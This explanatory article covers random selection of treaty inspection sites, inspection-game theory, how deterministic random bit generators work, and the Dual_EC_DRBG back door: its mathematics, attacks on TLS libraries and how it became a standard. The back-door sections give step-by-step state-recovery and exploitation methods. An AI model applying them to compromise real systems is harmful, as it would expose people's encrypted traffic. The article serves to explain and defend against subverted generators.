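# Subverted and weak random number generators, and what they mean for selecting treaty inspections

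## What does a random selection of inspections need from a random number generator?

A random number generator is a device or program that outputs numbers meant to be unpredictable. Encryption depends on these generators because a computer opening a private connection needs a secret number that no eavesdropper can guess. Lotteries, clinical trials and financial audits use them too. A bad generator is hard to notice because its output can look just like a good one's. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Security Agency supplied to standards bodies. Its design lets anyone who holds a particular secret predict its output.

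Treaties that limit weapons or dangerous materials can use a random draw to choose which sites inspectors visit. The host party is the state under inspection, the inspecting party is the state that sends the inspectors, and the selection generator is the random number generator whose output picks the sites. The two parties distrust each other, and one of them may have built the generator.

### Why inspectors choose at random

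Inspectors can rarely check everything. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects ordinary chemical plants to police the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. For 2015, its broadest category had 4,278 plant sites, and it had a budget to inspect 169 of them, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015). A fixed rota would cover them all in about 25 years, but every plant manager would know years ahead when the inspectors were due. A random draw covers no more plants per year, but no manager can count on a year without an inspection.

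The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* therefore requires OPCW staff to select these plants randomly, and it names "specially designed computer software" as one way to do it. The plants need not have equal odds of selection. Under the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), staff score each plant for its relevance to chemical weapons, then take 85% of first-time inspections from the top third of each country's plants, 10% from the middle third and 5% from the bottom. The last 5% is for deterrence, since even a plant with a low score may be inspected.

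Random selection does not make cheating impossible. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) argued that flawless inspection is unattainable and unnecessary, and that a workable system only has to make evasion extremely difficult. Random sampling lets both parties quantify that difficulty.

### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose a host party declares 1,000 sites and is breaking the treaty at 50 of them. In each round the inspecting party visits 10 different sites, and every set of 10 is equally likely.

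Write C(n,m) for the number of ways to choose m things out of n. There are C(1000,10) possible selections, and C(950,10) of them contain only innocent sites. The chance that a round misses every violation is the second number divided by the first:

C(950,10) / C(1000,10) = 950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 ≈ 0.597

The chance of detection is therefore 1 − 0.597, or about 40%. Over five independent rounds, the host escapes detection with probability 0.597⁵ ≈ 0.076, so the chance of detection rises to about 92%. If the host gains G by cheating undetected for all five rounds and loses L if caught, cheating benefits it on average only when G is more than about 12 times L.

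| Sites in violation, out of 1,000 | Detection in one round | Detection in five rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 40% | 92% |
| 200 | 89% | over 99.9% |

The chance of visiting at least one violating site depends mostly on the share of sites in violation and the number of visits. With 10,000 sites, 500 of them in violation, ten visits would still give about a 40% chance. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses the same formula for audits of private datasets and concludes, as the first rows of the table suggest, that a random audit works well against widespread cheating and badly against a handful of bad items.

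These figures assume that violations stay in one place and that an inspection always finds them. Moving contraband between rounds doesn't help a host that can't foresee the next draw. Moving it after the announcement but before the inspectors arrive helps a great deal. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state at least 120 hours' notice for these plants, and although it is hard to clean up a chemical plant in five days, deleting a file is much easier.

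The other assumption fails because instruments sometimes miss what they are looking for. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, works out how inspector spacecraft could search the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink network for hidden nuclear warheads. Inspecting a random tenth of the satellites gives a 37% chance of discovering a party that has hidden five warheads. With perfect instruments, the chance would be 41%. A one-in-ten chance of overlooking a warhead roughly accounts for the difference.

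The formula also covers only the declared sites. If the host has a 1,001st that it never listed, no draw will find it.

Independent rounds can select the same site twice. Removing visited sites from the list would raise the five-round figure only from 92.4% to 92.8%, and the host would then know that inspectors would never return to a site they had visited. The OPCW reserved 34 of its 169 inspections in 2015 for plants it had already visited.

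Researchers now propose the same kind of sampling for agreements on AI. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose letting inspectors challenge randomly chosen records of a data centre's traffic. They calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes short-notice requests to return randomly chosen chips, first to enforce export controls and perhaps later to monitor international agreements.

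### Sampling against an opponent who watches

The urn-style calculation treats the host as passive, but a real host watches the inspectors and adapts. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), an early analysis for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Dresher modelled the problem as a game between the two sides. The inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests, and the other side may tamper with the population to make detection less likely. The statistician Herbert Solomon had already written about sampling for arms inspection in a chapter of Melman's 1958 volume, but Dresher's game became the starting point for a long line of work.

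von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restates the rules. There are n periods and m inspections, with m smaller than n. The host can violate once, and it sees each inspection as it happens. If it violates during an inspection it loses 1, if it violates at any other time it gains 1, and if it behaves throughout it gets 0.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, the host can safely violate in the other. The best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3. A host that violates at once then gains 1 with probability 2/3 and loses 1 with probability 1/3, for an average gain of 1/3. A host that waits can violate safely if the inspector has already come, which has probability 1/3, and otherwise complies and gains nothing, so it also averages 1/3. Any other plan would let the host average more. The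 probability of inspecting first is less than one half because an unused inspection still deters a violation in the second period.

*On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, gives a simpler answer for a variant in which the violator has to act at some point. The inspector spreads the inspections uniformly at random, and the chance of catching the violator is the number of inspections divided by the number of periods. With sites in place of periods, this formula gives the 1% in the first row of the table.

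The inspector can also make the odds public. In von Stengel's version, an inspector who announces the probabilities and is bound by them does better than one who keeps them private, because the host then acts legally for as long as inspections remain. The outcome of each draw must stay hidden, so the host must not be able to predict the generator's output.

### How a generator works

A modern generator has two parts, as Kelsey, in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, puts it: an unpredictable process that produces a seed, and an algorithm that produces random-looking bits from the seed. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes the main standards for generators.)

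The unpredictable process is physical, such as electrical noise in a circuit or small variations in the timing of events inside a computer. Engineers measure unpredictability in bits of entropy. A fair coin toss has one bit, and a value equally likely to be any of N possibilities has log₂ N bits. Raw physical measurements are usually biased, so the generator condenses them into a shorter string, called the seed, which has more entropy per bit.

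Physical entropy is limited, so the generator stretches it. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe this stage as a deterministic algorithm: the same seed always gives the same numbers. NIST's name for such an algorithm is a deterministic random bit generator, or DRBG. It works like this:

- The seed sets the generator's state, a secret value that it holds internally.
- An output step computes some random-looking bits from the state and releases them.
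- An update step computes a new state from the old one, and the cycle repeats.

A hash function such as SHA-256 can perform both steps. It is easy to compute and, as far as anyone has shown, infeasible to reverse. Hashing the state together with the word "output" gives the released bits, and hashing it together with the word "next" gives the new state. Someone who sees only the released bits can't work back to the state, but anyone who knows the state can use the same steps to compute every later number.

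Generators also reseed, mixing fresh entropy into the state from time to time, so that a thief who copied the old state can no longer predict the output. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current rules for combining entropy sources with deterministic generators, including when and how to reseed.

A selection generator must also turn its bits into a choice of sites. A program can number the sites 0 to 999 and read the output ten bits at a time, which gives numbers from 0 to 1,023. It discards repeats and anything above 999, and stops when it has ten sites. If it instead wrapped the numbers above 999 back to the start, so that 1,000 counted as 0 and 1,001 as 1, the first 24 sites would be twice as likely to come up as the rest.

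### Three requirements

A selection generator has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can predict the selection before the host party has fixed its declarations.
- Nobody can steer the selection.
- Both parties can check afterwards that the selection came out as the agreed procedure prescribes.

NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* project publishes fresh random numbers for anyone to use. Its goals for audits in general are much the same: auditors should not be able to bias the choice, the people under audit should not be able to know it in advance, and the public should be able to verify it.

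A host that knows the ten sites beforehand can clear them out and bring the 40% down to zero. The order of events matters as much as secrecy. If the host can still edit its list after it learns that the draw will be numbers 17, 203 and so on, it can put innocent sites at those positions instead of cleaning anything up. The OPCW freezes its data before its Director-General runs the selection program.

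A party can steer a selection without predicting it, if it can draw in private and secretly redraw until it gets a result it likes. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a holder of 1,000 items, ten of them bad, who must reveal 100 at random. The holder escapes detection with probability 0.35 in one honest draw and 0.88 with five hidden attempts. The inspecting party also has a motive to steer the draw. It could send its inspectors to places that interest its intelligence services and claim the sites were chosen at random.

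After the selection, anyone with the random number and the frozen list can easily rerun the procedure and check that it gives the same ten sites. It would give the same sites even if one party had made the number up, so the parties also need evidence that the number came from a source neither of them controlled, which is harder to verify.

A selection has to stay secret only until the inspectors are ready to act on it, whereas an encryption key has to stay secret for good, because an eavesdropper can record a message today and read it whenever the key leaks. Once the selection is announced, the parties can publish the random number behind it and let each other examine it, which nobody can do with a key. In this respect a selection is like a nonce, a random number that a protocol sends in the open and uses once. NIST also warns, in slides on its public random numbers, that they are not for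 making secret keys.

Publishing a selection, however, reveals information about the generator's output. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 sites from 1,000, so each published selection reveals log₂ C(1000,10), or about 78 bits. If the parties also publish the order in which the sites came up, that grows to about 100 bits. A sound generator stays unpredictable no matter how many selections are published. But if the seed had only 40 bits of entropy, a computer could try all of the roughly one trillion possible seeds, and almost certainly only the true one would reproduce the ten published sites. Whoever ran that search could then predict every later selection, unless the generator had been reseeded in the meantime.

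## How does the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG let its designer predict later numbers?

An observer who knows one particular integer can work out the state of Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short) from about 32 bytes of output, and then predict every number that follows, however good the seed. Whoever chose the algorithm's constants could have kept that integer, and nobody else has a practical way of finding it.

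### Points on a curve

Dual EC does its arithmetic on an elliptic curve, which here is the set of pairs of whole numbers (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime p. "Modulo p" means dividing by p and keeping only the remainder. Two points on the curve can be added by a rule that always gives another point on the curve. Adding k copies of a point Q gives the point written kQ. Each point (x, y) has a mirror image (x, −y), and if two points are mirror images, multiplying both by the same k gives two points that are also mirror images.

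The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 is small enough to write out in full. It contains the point Q = (5,1), whose first 18 multiples, starting with Q itself, are:

(5,1), (6,3), (10,6), (3,1), (9,16), (16,13), (0,6), (13,7), (7,6), (7,11), (13,10), (0,11), (16,4), (9,1), (3,16), (10,11), (6,14), (5,16)

The 19th multiple is a special point that plays the part of zero, and after it the list repeats, so Q has order 19.

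*Description of Dual EC* explains that computing kQ from k takes only about log₂ k steps, because a computer can repeatedly double Q and add up the multiples it needs. A 256-bit k takes about 256 doublings. The reverse problem, finding k from Q and kQ, is the discrete logarithm problem. It is trivial on the toy curve, where (0,6) is seventh on the list, so k is 7. But P-256, the curve that Dual EC normally uses, has about 10⁷⁷ points, and the best published method of finding k on it takes around 2¹²⁸ steps.

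### The algorithm

Dual EC has two public constants, the points P and Q. (They are the "dual" in the name.) Its state s is a 256-bit integer. Write x(R) for the x-coordinate of a point R. In its simplest form the generator repeats two steps:

- Output: compute x(sQ), drop the top 16 bits, and release the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes.
- Update: replace s with s' = x(sP).

The standard puts the update before the output, which only changes where the sequence starts.

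An observer can mostly reconstruct the point sQ from the output, since only 16 bits are missing, but recovering s from sQ is a discrete logarithm problem. Computing sP from sQ, which would give the next state, looks just as hard if P and Q are unrelated.

### From one output to the next state

In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed what happens if they do. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, supposed that someone knows an integer d with P = dQ. Then

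d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The left side is something the attacker can compute from the output. The x-coordinate of the right side is the next state. The attack goes like this:

1. Take one 30-byte output and try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Each gives a candidate x-coordinate.
2. For each candidate, look for a y that satisfies the curve equation. About half have none, which leaves roughly 2¹⁵ candidate points R. Where there are two values of y, either will do, because mirror images lead to the same x-coordinate in the end.
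3. Compute x(dR) for each. One of these numbers is the next state.
4. Run the generator one step from each candidate state and compare the result with the next few bytes of real output.

Shumow and Ferguson tested this with a Q they had made themselves. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify a single state, with 30 used for the attack and two for the check. A single core of an ordinary 2013 server processor can do the search in 3.7 seconds.

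It is easy to make a pair of points with a known d. P was already fixed as the standard base point of P-256, so, as *The basic back door* describes, the designer can pick a secret integer e, publish Q = eP, and compute d as the inverse of e modulo the order of the curve. Nothing about the published Q looks odd. A suitable d exists even if Q was chosen at random, because every point on this curve except zero is a multiple of every other. There is a back door only if somebody knows d. Shumow and Ferguson took care not to accuse NIST of planting one, because they could prove that d existed but couldn't tell whether anyone knew it.

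The toy curve shows the whole thing. Let Q = (5,1) and d = 7, so that P = 7Q = (0,6). (A designer starting from P would have chosen e = 11, since 7 × 11 = 77, which is 1 more than a multiple of 19.) To keep things simple, the toy generator releases the whole x-coordinate and drops nothing. Starting from state 5, it runs as follows:

| State s | sQ | Output x(sQ) | sP | Next state x(sP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
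| 5 | (9,16) | 9 | (10,11) | 10 |
| 10 | (7,11) | 7 | (16,4) | 16 |
| 16 | (10,11) | 10 | (6,14) | 6 |

An observer sees only the output 9. Two points on the curve have that x-coordinate, (9,1) and (9,16). The observer picks (9,16) and multiplies it by 7 to get (10,11), so the next state is 10. (Picking (9,1) gives (10,6), and so the same state.) From there the observer can run the generator without knowing that the first state was 5. State 10 outputs 7 and moves to state 16, which outputs 10.

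Shumow and Ferguson suggested two repairs. The first was to drop more bits of each x-coordinate. Dropping half would force the attacker to try 2¹²⁸ guesses per block instead of 2¹⁶. The second was to generate a fresh random Q for each copy of the generator. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, likewise accepts that the algorithm is secure if P and Q are randomly generated. A designer can prove that they were by deriving each point from a hash of a published string, since nobody knows how to choose a string that produces a point with a known d. The standard nevertheless kept the original points.

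### The step that appeared in 2007

The standard lets a program mix in some extra data whenever it asks for output, such as a clock reading or a counter. NIST's term for this is additional input. The generator hashes the input and combines the hash with the state by XOR (written ⊕), which flips each bit of the state wherever the hash has a 1. In the June 2006 version, a request for one block of output went like this:

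1. Compute t = s ⊕ Hash(input).
2. Replace s with x(tP).
3. Output x(sQ), minus the top 16 bits.

This broke the back door, apparently by accident. The attacker can still recover sQ from the output and multiply it by d to get sP. But the next request uses (s ⊕ Hash(input))P instead, which the attacker can't compute without knowing s, even if the input is easy to guess, like the time of day.

The generator combines the hash with the state by XOR, which, unlike addition, doesn't carry. If it used addition, the attacker could add Hash(input)P to sP to find the next state. On the toy curve, suppose the state is 5 and the hash is 3. Their sum is 8, but 5 ⊕ 3 is 6 (in binary, 101 and 011 give 110). An attacker who knows 5P = (10,11) and 3P = (6,3) can add them to get 8P = (5,16) and will expect the next state to be 5. The generator instead computes 6P = (3,1) and moves to state 3.

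The attacker could guess the hidden bits of s. Each 1 in the hash either adds a power of two to the state or subtracts it, depending on one of those bits. The toy hash has two 1s, so there are four cases to try. A 256-bit hash has about 128 1s, so there are about 2¹²⁸ cases. *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, a page on the website that accompanies Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen's paper, notes that guessing is much easier when the number of 1s is far from average, but that this rarely happens unless the attacker controls the input.

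Additional input never fully blocked the attack. Programs that supplied none were as exposed as before, and so were programs that asked for more than 30 bytes at a time, because the generator absorbs the input only at the start of a request. An attacker with two blocks from the same request can use the first to compute the state that produced the second, and so knows s when the next request arrives.

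In March 2007 NIST published a revised standard, Barker and Kelsey's *Recommendation for Random Number Generation Using Deterministic Random Bit Generators (Revised)*. It added a fourth step at the end of every request:

4. Replace s with x(sP).

The next request now starts from x(sP), which the attacker can compute. The attacker can XOR this state with a guess at the input and carry on, so the back door works again whenever the input is guessable. Outsiders were slow to notice, perhaps because NIST did not add the new step to its diagram of the generator. Tanja Lange spotted the change in January 2014.

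The official reason was "backtracking resistance", by which NIST meant that a thief who steals the current state should not be able to compute numbers that the generator has already released. The name suggests a broader defence against working backwards from outputs to earlier outputs, but Dual EC never had that problem. In the 2006 version, a thief who stole s could compute x(sQ), the most recent output, but not older ones, because getting back to the previous state would mean solving a discrete logarithm.

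Critics reply that this flaw was tiny and the fix was odd. According to *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, a thief who could copy the generator's state could probably copy the long-term keys too, and an application that needed to protect its last output could generate one extra block and discard it. The better fix was to release the output first, then mix in the input and update the state. That gives full backtracking resistance with two multiplications per block instead of three. The back door would also have remained unusable against anyone who supplied input with each one-block request.

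According to a theory on the same page, the NSA's original design had no additional input, NIST added it to match the other generators in the standard, and the NSA then noticed the damage and persuaded NIST to add the step. The step's effect is certain, but no public document confirms this explanation, and the page itself calls the intent unclear. A committee might also have added the step at the end because it wanted the smallest possible edit.

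### Attacks on real software

An attacker who knows d also needs to see enough of the generator's output. The obvious source is TLS, the protocol that protects https web connections. At the start of a connection, the server sends an unencrypted nonce containing 28 random bytes, and usually a session ID of up to 32 bytes that may also be random. It also uses secret random numbers to make the encryption keys. If all these numbers come from one generator, an eavesdropper who knows d might be able to work out the secret ones from the public ones. But the nonce's 28 random bytes are two short of a full Dual EC block, so the attacker has to guess 32 bits instead of 16.

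Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*, tested how well this works on four widely used libraries: Microsoft's SChannel, the government-certified version of the open-source OpenSSL, and the C and Java versions of BSAFE, which RSA Security sold to other software makers. They didn't know the d behind the official points, so they generated their own secret e, computed a new Q from it, and replaced the official Q in each library. For SChannel and BSAFE, this meant reverse-engineering the compiled programs and, in some cases, bypassing self-checks that would have detected the change. They then recorded TLS connections and attacked the recordings with a cluster of 16 processors.

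| Library and situation | What the attacker has to guess | Worst-case time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BSAFE for C | 16 bits, and where the block starts | 0.04 minutes |
| BSAFE for Java | 32 bits | 64 minutes |
| SChannel, with an earlier connection recorded | 32 bits | 63 minutes |
| SChannel, with one connection only | about 34 bits | 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL (repaired), only the clock's microseconds unknown | 16 bits, then 20 bits of input | 0.02 minutes |
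| OpenSSL (repaired), process number unknown too | 16 bits, then 35 bits of input | 83 minutes |

Small programming decisions account for most of the difference in attack times. BSAFE for C saves unused bytes from one request for the next. As a side effect, the session ID and the nonce together always contain one unbroken 30-byte block, so the attack takes about two seconds. The Java version doesn't fill its session ID from Dual EC, so the attacker has only the 28 bytes of the nonce.

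SChannel makes its secret key before its nonce, so an eavesdropper can't use the nonce to predict the key of the same connection. The eavesdropper has to use the nonce of an earlier connection or the session ID, part of which SChannel scrambles before sending it. Because of a bug, SChannel also computes the extra update step added in 2007 but ignores the result, which in effect gives the 2006 version. This did not protect its users, because SChannel supplies no additional input.

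Of the four, only OpenSSL supplied additional input, which consisted of the time, a counter and the number that the operating system gives to the running program. Each bit of the counter that the attacker doesn't know doubles the 83 minutes. OpenSSL would also have been vulnerable under the 2006 rules, because it asks for 32 bytes for its session ID, which is more than the 30 in one block of output. None of the team's attacks depended on the 2007 change.

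The OpenSSL results are for a repaired copy, because Dual EC didn't run in the certified version. US government rules required a generator to check that no block of output repeats the one before. Edge (2014) explains in *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw* that OpenSSL generated a throwaway block before the first check, but its Dual EC code then failed to update the state. The next block came out the same, so the check failed and the generator shut down. Users of the certified OpenSSL were safe from Dual EC because it couldn't run, unless a vendor had quietly fixed the bug.

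Checkoway and colleagues estimate that the electricity for a typical attack costs between $0.00001 and $1, except against OpenSSL. The attacker can work from old recordings of connections. If the server signs with DSA or ECDSA, two common methods, breaking a single connection also reveals the server's long-term signing key, which lets the attacker impersonate it. It is harder to say how many servers were exposed. In a scan that drew replies from 21.8 million servers, the team found 720 with identifying marks of BSAFE for Java, but BSAFE for C leaves no such marks by default. About 2.7 million appeared to use SChannel, which uses Dual EC only if someone turns it on. The experiments show what a holder of d could do, but they aren't evidence that anyone did it.

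The same kind of detail would matter for a selection generator. Suppose Dual EC drew 10 sites out of 1,000 and the parties published them in order. Each selection would reveal about 100 bits of a 240-bit block, leaving some 156 bits of the x-coordinate unknown, far too many to guess. If the program threw away the rest of the block each time, the holder of d could not use the back door. Few reviewers would think of saving leftover bits as a security decision, but if the program saved them for the next round, as BSAFE for C does, the first three selections would expose one whole block and part of a second to check guesses against. The holder of d could then predict the fourth selection and all later ones, with a little more guessing if the program had occasionally discarded a number.

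### Extended Random

A proposal to lengthen the TLS nonce would have removed the attacker's main difficulty. In *Extended Random Values for TLS*, Rescorla and Salter (2009) proposed an optional extension to let the two ends of a connection exchange up to 65,535 extra random bytes in the open. Salter worked at the NSA, Rescorla was an outside consultant, and the US Department of Defense paid for the work. The stated reason was the Department's view that each side's public randomness should be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity", and that the existing 224 bits were too few.

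When Extended Random exposes a full block of Dual EC output, the attacker has about 2¹⁵ candidate points to check instead of about 2³¹, a reduction by a factor of 65,536. This hardly matters for one connection but matters a lot for mass surveillance. Dual EC also has versions for two larger curves, P-384 and P-521, with blocks of 46 and 63 bytes. Ordinary TLS reveals so little of these blocks that the attacker would have to guess at least 160 bits, which is infeasible. Extended Random makes the attack on these versions practical.

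Bernstein and colleagues found no security benefit to offset this. "Cryptographic parity" isn't a standard term, and the proposal doesn't define it. They calculate that a server with a working generator could produce 10¹⁸ nonces of 224 bits with less than a 10⁻³¹ chance of repeating one. Longer nonces do no harm, though, if the generator is working.

Ptacek (2015), in *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?*, thinks that Dual EC is a back door but leans against the view that Extended Random was part of the plot. He argues that the government sponsored it openly, which would be an unsubtle way to carry out sabotage. Most of the five related proposals made between 2006 and 2012 were meant for government systems, not the public web. Some would only have added room to send arbitrary data, and in one case a volunteer in the standards group, not the government, insisted that the extra bytes be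 random. He concedes that the timing and the usefulness to an attacker are strong arguments on the other side.

The standards group never adopted any version that specified how to send the extra bytes, but RSA still implemented Extended Random in BSAFE. Checkoway's team found the code in the Java library, switched off, and had no evidence that RSA had shipped it switched on. That evidence later turned up in some Canon office printers. They couldn't handle connections from browsers that used the newest version of TLS, because their copy of BSAFE had Extended Random active under an identification number that the new version used for something else. Green, who had worked on the 2014 experiments, points out in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that these were off-the-shelf printers with no apparent connection to government. This weakens the argument that the feature was only ever for official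 use, though it is better evidence of what RSA shipped than of why the NSA asked for it. Neither Green nor Ptacek suspects Rescorla of knowingly helping to weaken TLS.

### A back door that only its maker can use

Most weaknesses, such as a 40-bit seed, are open to anyone who finds them, but exploiting the back door in Dual EC requires knowing d. Shumow and Ferguson explained the whole attack in public and still couldn't carry it out against the official points. Neither could the 2014 team, which had working code for four libraries. P and Q behave like a public key, and d is the matching private key. Cryptographers call this kind of trap kleptographic. It appeals to an intelligence agency because the agency can let its own country's companies and officials use the generator, and rivals who study every line of the code still can't read their traffic.

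That protection depends on the secrecy of d, a 32-byte number that someone could copy. It also depends on nobody replacing the official Q with their own, as an intruder did in firewalls made by Juniper Networks. It would end entirely if discrete logarithms on these curves became computable, through either better mathematics or a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm.

Shumow and Ferguson stressed that the generator's unpredictability rests on a single instance of the discrete logarithm problem for each curve, since everyone who uses the official points shares the same d. Anyone who solved it could read recorded TLS connections going back years. Past inspections would be safe, but the solver, like the designer, could predict every later selection made with the same generator.

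## How did Dual_EC_DRBG become a standard after experts had objected?

The NSA designed Dual EC, and NIST relied on the NSA for advice about it. Before NIST published the algorithm in June 2006, one of NIST's own cryptographers had asked where the point Q came from, a Canadian company had described the back door in a patent application, and researchers in Norway and the Netherlands had objected. NIST still kept the algorithm in its standard for nine years.

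### Three committees and one text

Dual EC went through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and NIST at about the same time. The work began around 1998 in an ANSI banking-standards committee, on a document called X9.82. Kelsey, who joined for NIST in 2003, recalls that the work made very little progress at first and then became mainly a US government project, run by NIST and the NSA with some help from Canada's signals intelligence agency. NIST's own version, Special Publication 800-90, followed from 2005 with the same authors and nearly the same text.

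Academic cryptographers usually find the faults in a proposed standard, but few saw this proposal early. ANSI charges so much for membership that few universities join, and ISO admits only national standards bodies. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) suggests that the NSA started with these bodies to avoid scrutiny. That is an inference about motive, and ANSI's X9.82 committee was an obvious place to propose a generator anyway, since it was already writing a standard for them. But NIST knew a better way, having chosen the AES encryption standard, approved in 2001, through an open competition in which researchers from around the world published attacks on the candidates.

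By the summer of 2003, ISO had its own draft standard for random number generators, which did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted, 19 approved it, and most of the 150 or so comments asked for small corrections. The US delegation objected to the "whole document" and offered a 153-page replacement based on X9.82, though it admitted that X9.82 was unfinished. The replacement included Dual EC, with the same P and Q that NIST later published. ISO agreed and published the result in 2005. Bernstein and colleagues call this a takeover. The vote and the US comment are on record, but the comment came from the US national body, and the NSA's part in it is inferred.

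NIST's standard lists two authors, Elaine Barker and Kelsey, both from NIST. Kelsey later conceded that the coauthors from the NSA appeared only in the acknowledgements. Several NSA employees attended the public workshop in July 2004 where NIST discussed the candidates, but Don Johnson, of the security company Entrust, presented Dual EC. It was about a thousand times slower than its rivals. In his slides, Johnson justified this by "increased assurance", the idea that its security rested on a well-studied mathematical problem. Bernstein and colleagues know of no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC.

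NIST was badly placed to check the design. It had four cryptographers on staff when it approved Dual EC, according to Kostyuk and Landau. In an internal draft on how to choose between the generators, Kelsey wrote "here's the limit of my competence" next to the passage on number theory and asked for help from two colleagues or "one of the NSA guys", even though the NSA had supplied the design.

### Where Q came from

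On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson, under the subject "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC", to ask where Q came from. Johnson answered within half an hour that P was the standard base point of the curve and Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". (That private key is the integer e with Q = eP, and anyone who has it can compute d.) Johnson added that Q could instead be another "canonical" point, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". A canonical point comes from a fixed public procedure, so using one would have made it much harder for the designers to know d.

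Kelsey forwarded the answer to a colleague the same day. In 2014 he wrote, "I didn't catch why this was significant then". The emails are good evidence that the NSA turned down a safer way to choose Q, though they contain Johnson's account of the decision and no reason for it. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for telling Johnson not to discuss the idea.

The question came up again in 2005, when Ferguson reported the back door to the ANSI committee, two years before his public talk with Shumow. By Kelsey's account, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way", that devices already using them needed to pass FIPS validation, and that other users could generate their own points. In FIPS validation, accredited laboratories test cryptographic products for the US government, and many products have to pass before agencies can buy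 them.

According to Kelsey's 2013 slides, the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat" to the committee. The obvious fix was to generate new points in a way that anyone could verify, but at least one vendor had already built a product with the old ones. NIST had looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the algorithm and found none. Kostyuk and Landau argue that it should have asked whether someone could have corrupted it, to which the answer was yes.

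NIST compromised by adding an appendix on how to generate fresh points. But as *The basic back door* points out, the same standard advised against using fresh points, "to avoid using potentially weak points", and accepted only the supplied ones for FIPS validation. A company that took the experts' warning seriously and generated its own Q could not get its generator certified, and as far as Kelsey knows, nobody ever generated one. NIST later described the appendix as having mitigated the problem, which is hard to accept given the FIPS rule. But the editors may have left the rule in by oversight, since it was already in the June 2004 draft, before the appendix existed.

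### Objections from outside

NIST published its draft in December 2005 and gave the public six and a half weeks to comment. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, sent in a paper showing that Dual EC's output was more biased than Johnson had admitted in his slides.

The bias arises because the generator drops so few bits. About half of the 65,536 ways to fill in a block's dropped bits give a point on the curve, but the number varies from block to block, typically by about 128. Blocks with more valid completions come up more often, so some are about 0.4% likelier than average. With a few hundred thousand blocks, an observer can tell Dual EC from true randomness by counting valid completions, without knowing d.

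A bias this small would make no practical difference to a draw of inspection sites, and Gjøsteen called the practical impact modest. But the only argument for Dual EC was its mathematical assurance, and Gjøsteen argued that a generator of that kind should not have such flaws. In May 2006 Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, in Eindhoven, improved the attack, backed it with experiments and called the generator insecure. The obvious remedy was to release far fewer bits per block, but they thought that even then there would be "no reasons to use this generator".

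That remedy, which Shumow and Ferguson also suggested a year later, would have closed the back door too. But NIST published the standard in June without reducing the bias. Gjøsteen's paper had missed the 1 February deadline, but NIST acted on other late comments, from Johnson and an engineer at Pitney Bowes, and was still editing the text in May.

By then the Canadian company Certicom, which specialised in elliptic curves, had known about the back door for more than a year. In January 2005 it filed a provisional patent application naming Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone as inventors. They had noticed that whoever set the points might hold "a trapdoor", and they proposed using it for key escrow, a deliberate back door for law enforcement. They suggested that an attacker could use the random values at the start of a TLS connection as the generator's output. They described how to prevent a trapdoor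 by deriving the points from hashes.

Brown and Vanstone took part in the ANSI discussions but apparently did not report the problem there. Brown said in 2014 that the patent had been a way to make the possibility public "at first quietly", and that Brown had expected later publicity to make NIST withdraw the default points. The patent application went online in July 2006, a month after NIST published its standard, and hardly anyone noticed it until December 2013.

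The US government had seen the patent application earlier. The patent office refers sensitive applications to defence agencies, which can ask to keep them secret, and it sent this one to the Department of Defense in spring 2005. The Department, which includes the NSA, recommended against secrecy in February 2006, and the NSA itself recommended against secrecy for the full application in April 2007. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA knew of the back door by April 2005 at the latest. The patent file shows that the Department had a written description by then, but not who read the description or whether they told the people working on the standard.

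Shumow and Ferguson's talk in August 2007 finally drew attention to the back door. Schneier (2007), in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, told readers not to use Dual EC "under any circumstances". He was still puzzled, because the generator seemed too obvious as a back door and was too slow for anyone to choose willingly for ordinary use. Outsiders could not know whether the NSA, one of its employees or anyone else had the secret.

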